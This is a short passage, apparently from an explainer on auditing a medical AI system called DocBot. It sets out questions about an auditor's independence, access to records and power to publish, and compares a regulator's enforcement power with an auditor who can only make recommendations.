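Before relying on either kind of audit, a patient or journalist should find out who chose the auditor, who pays her, which records she can see, whether she can publish her findings without the company's consent, and what happens after a bad result. If a regulator can take DocBot off the market, the hospital has a strong reason to fix it. If the auditor can only make recommendations, publishing them may be the only pressure she can apply.
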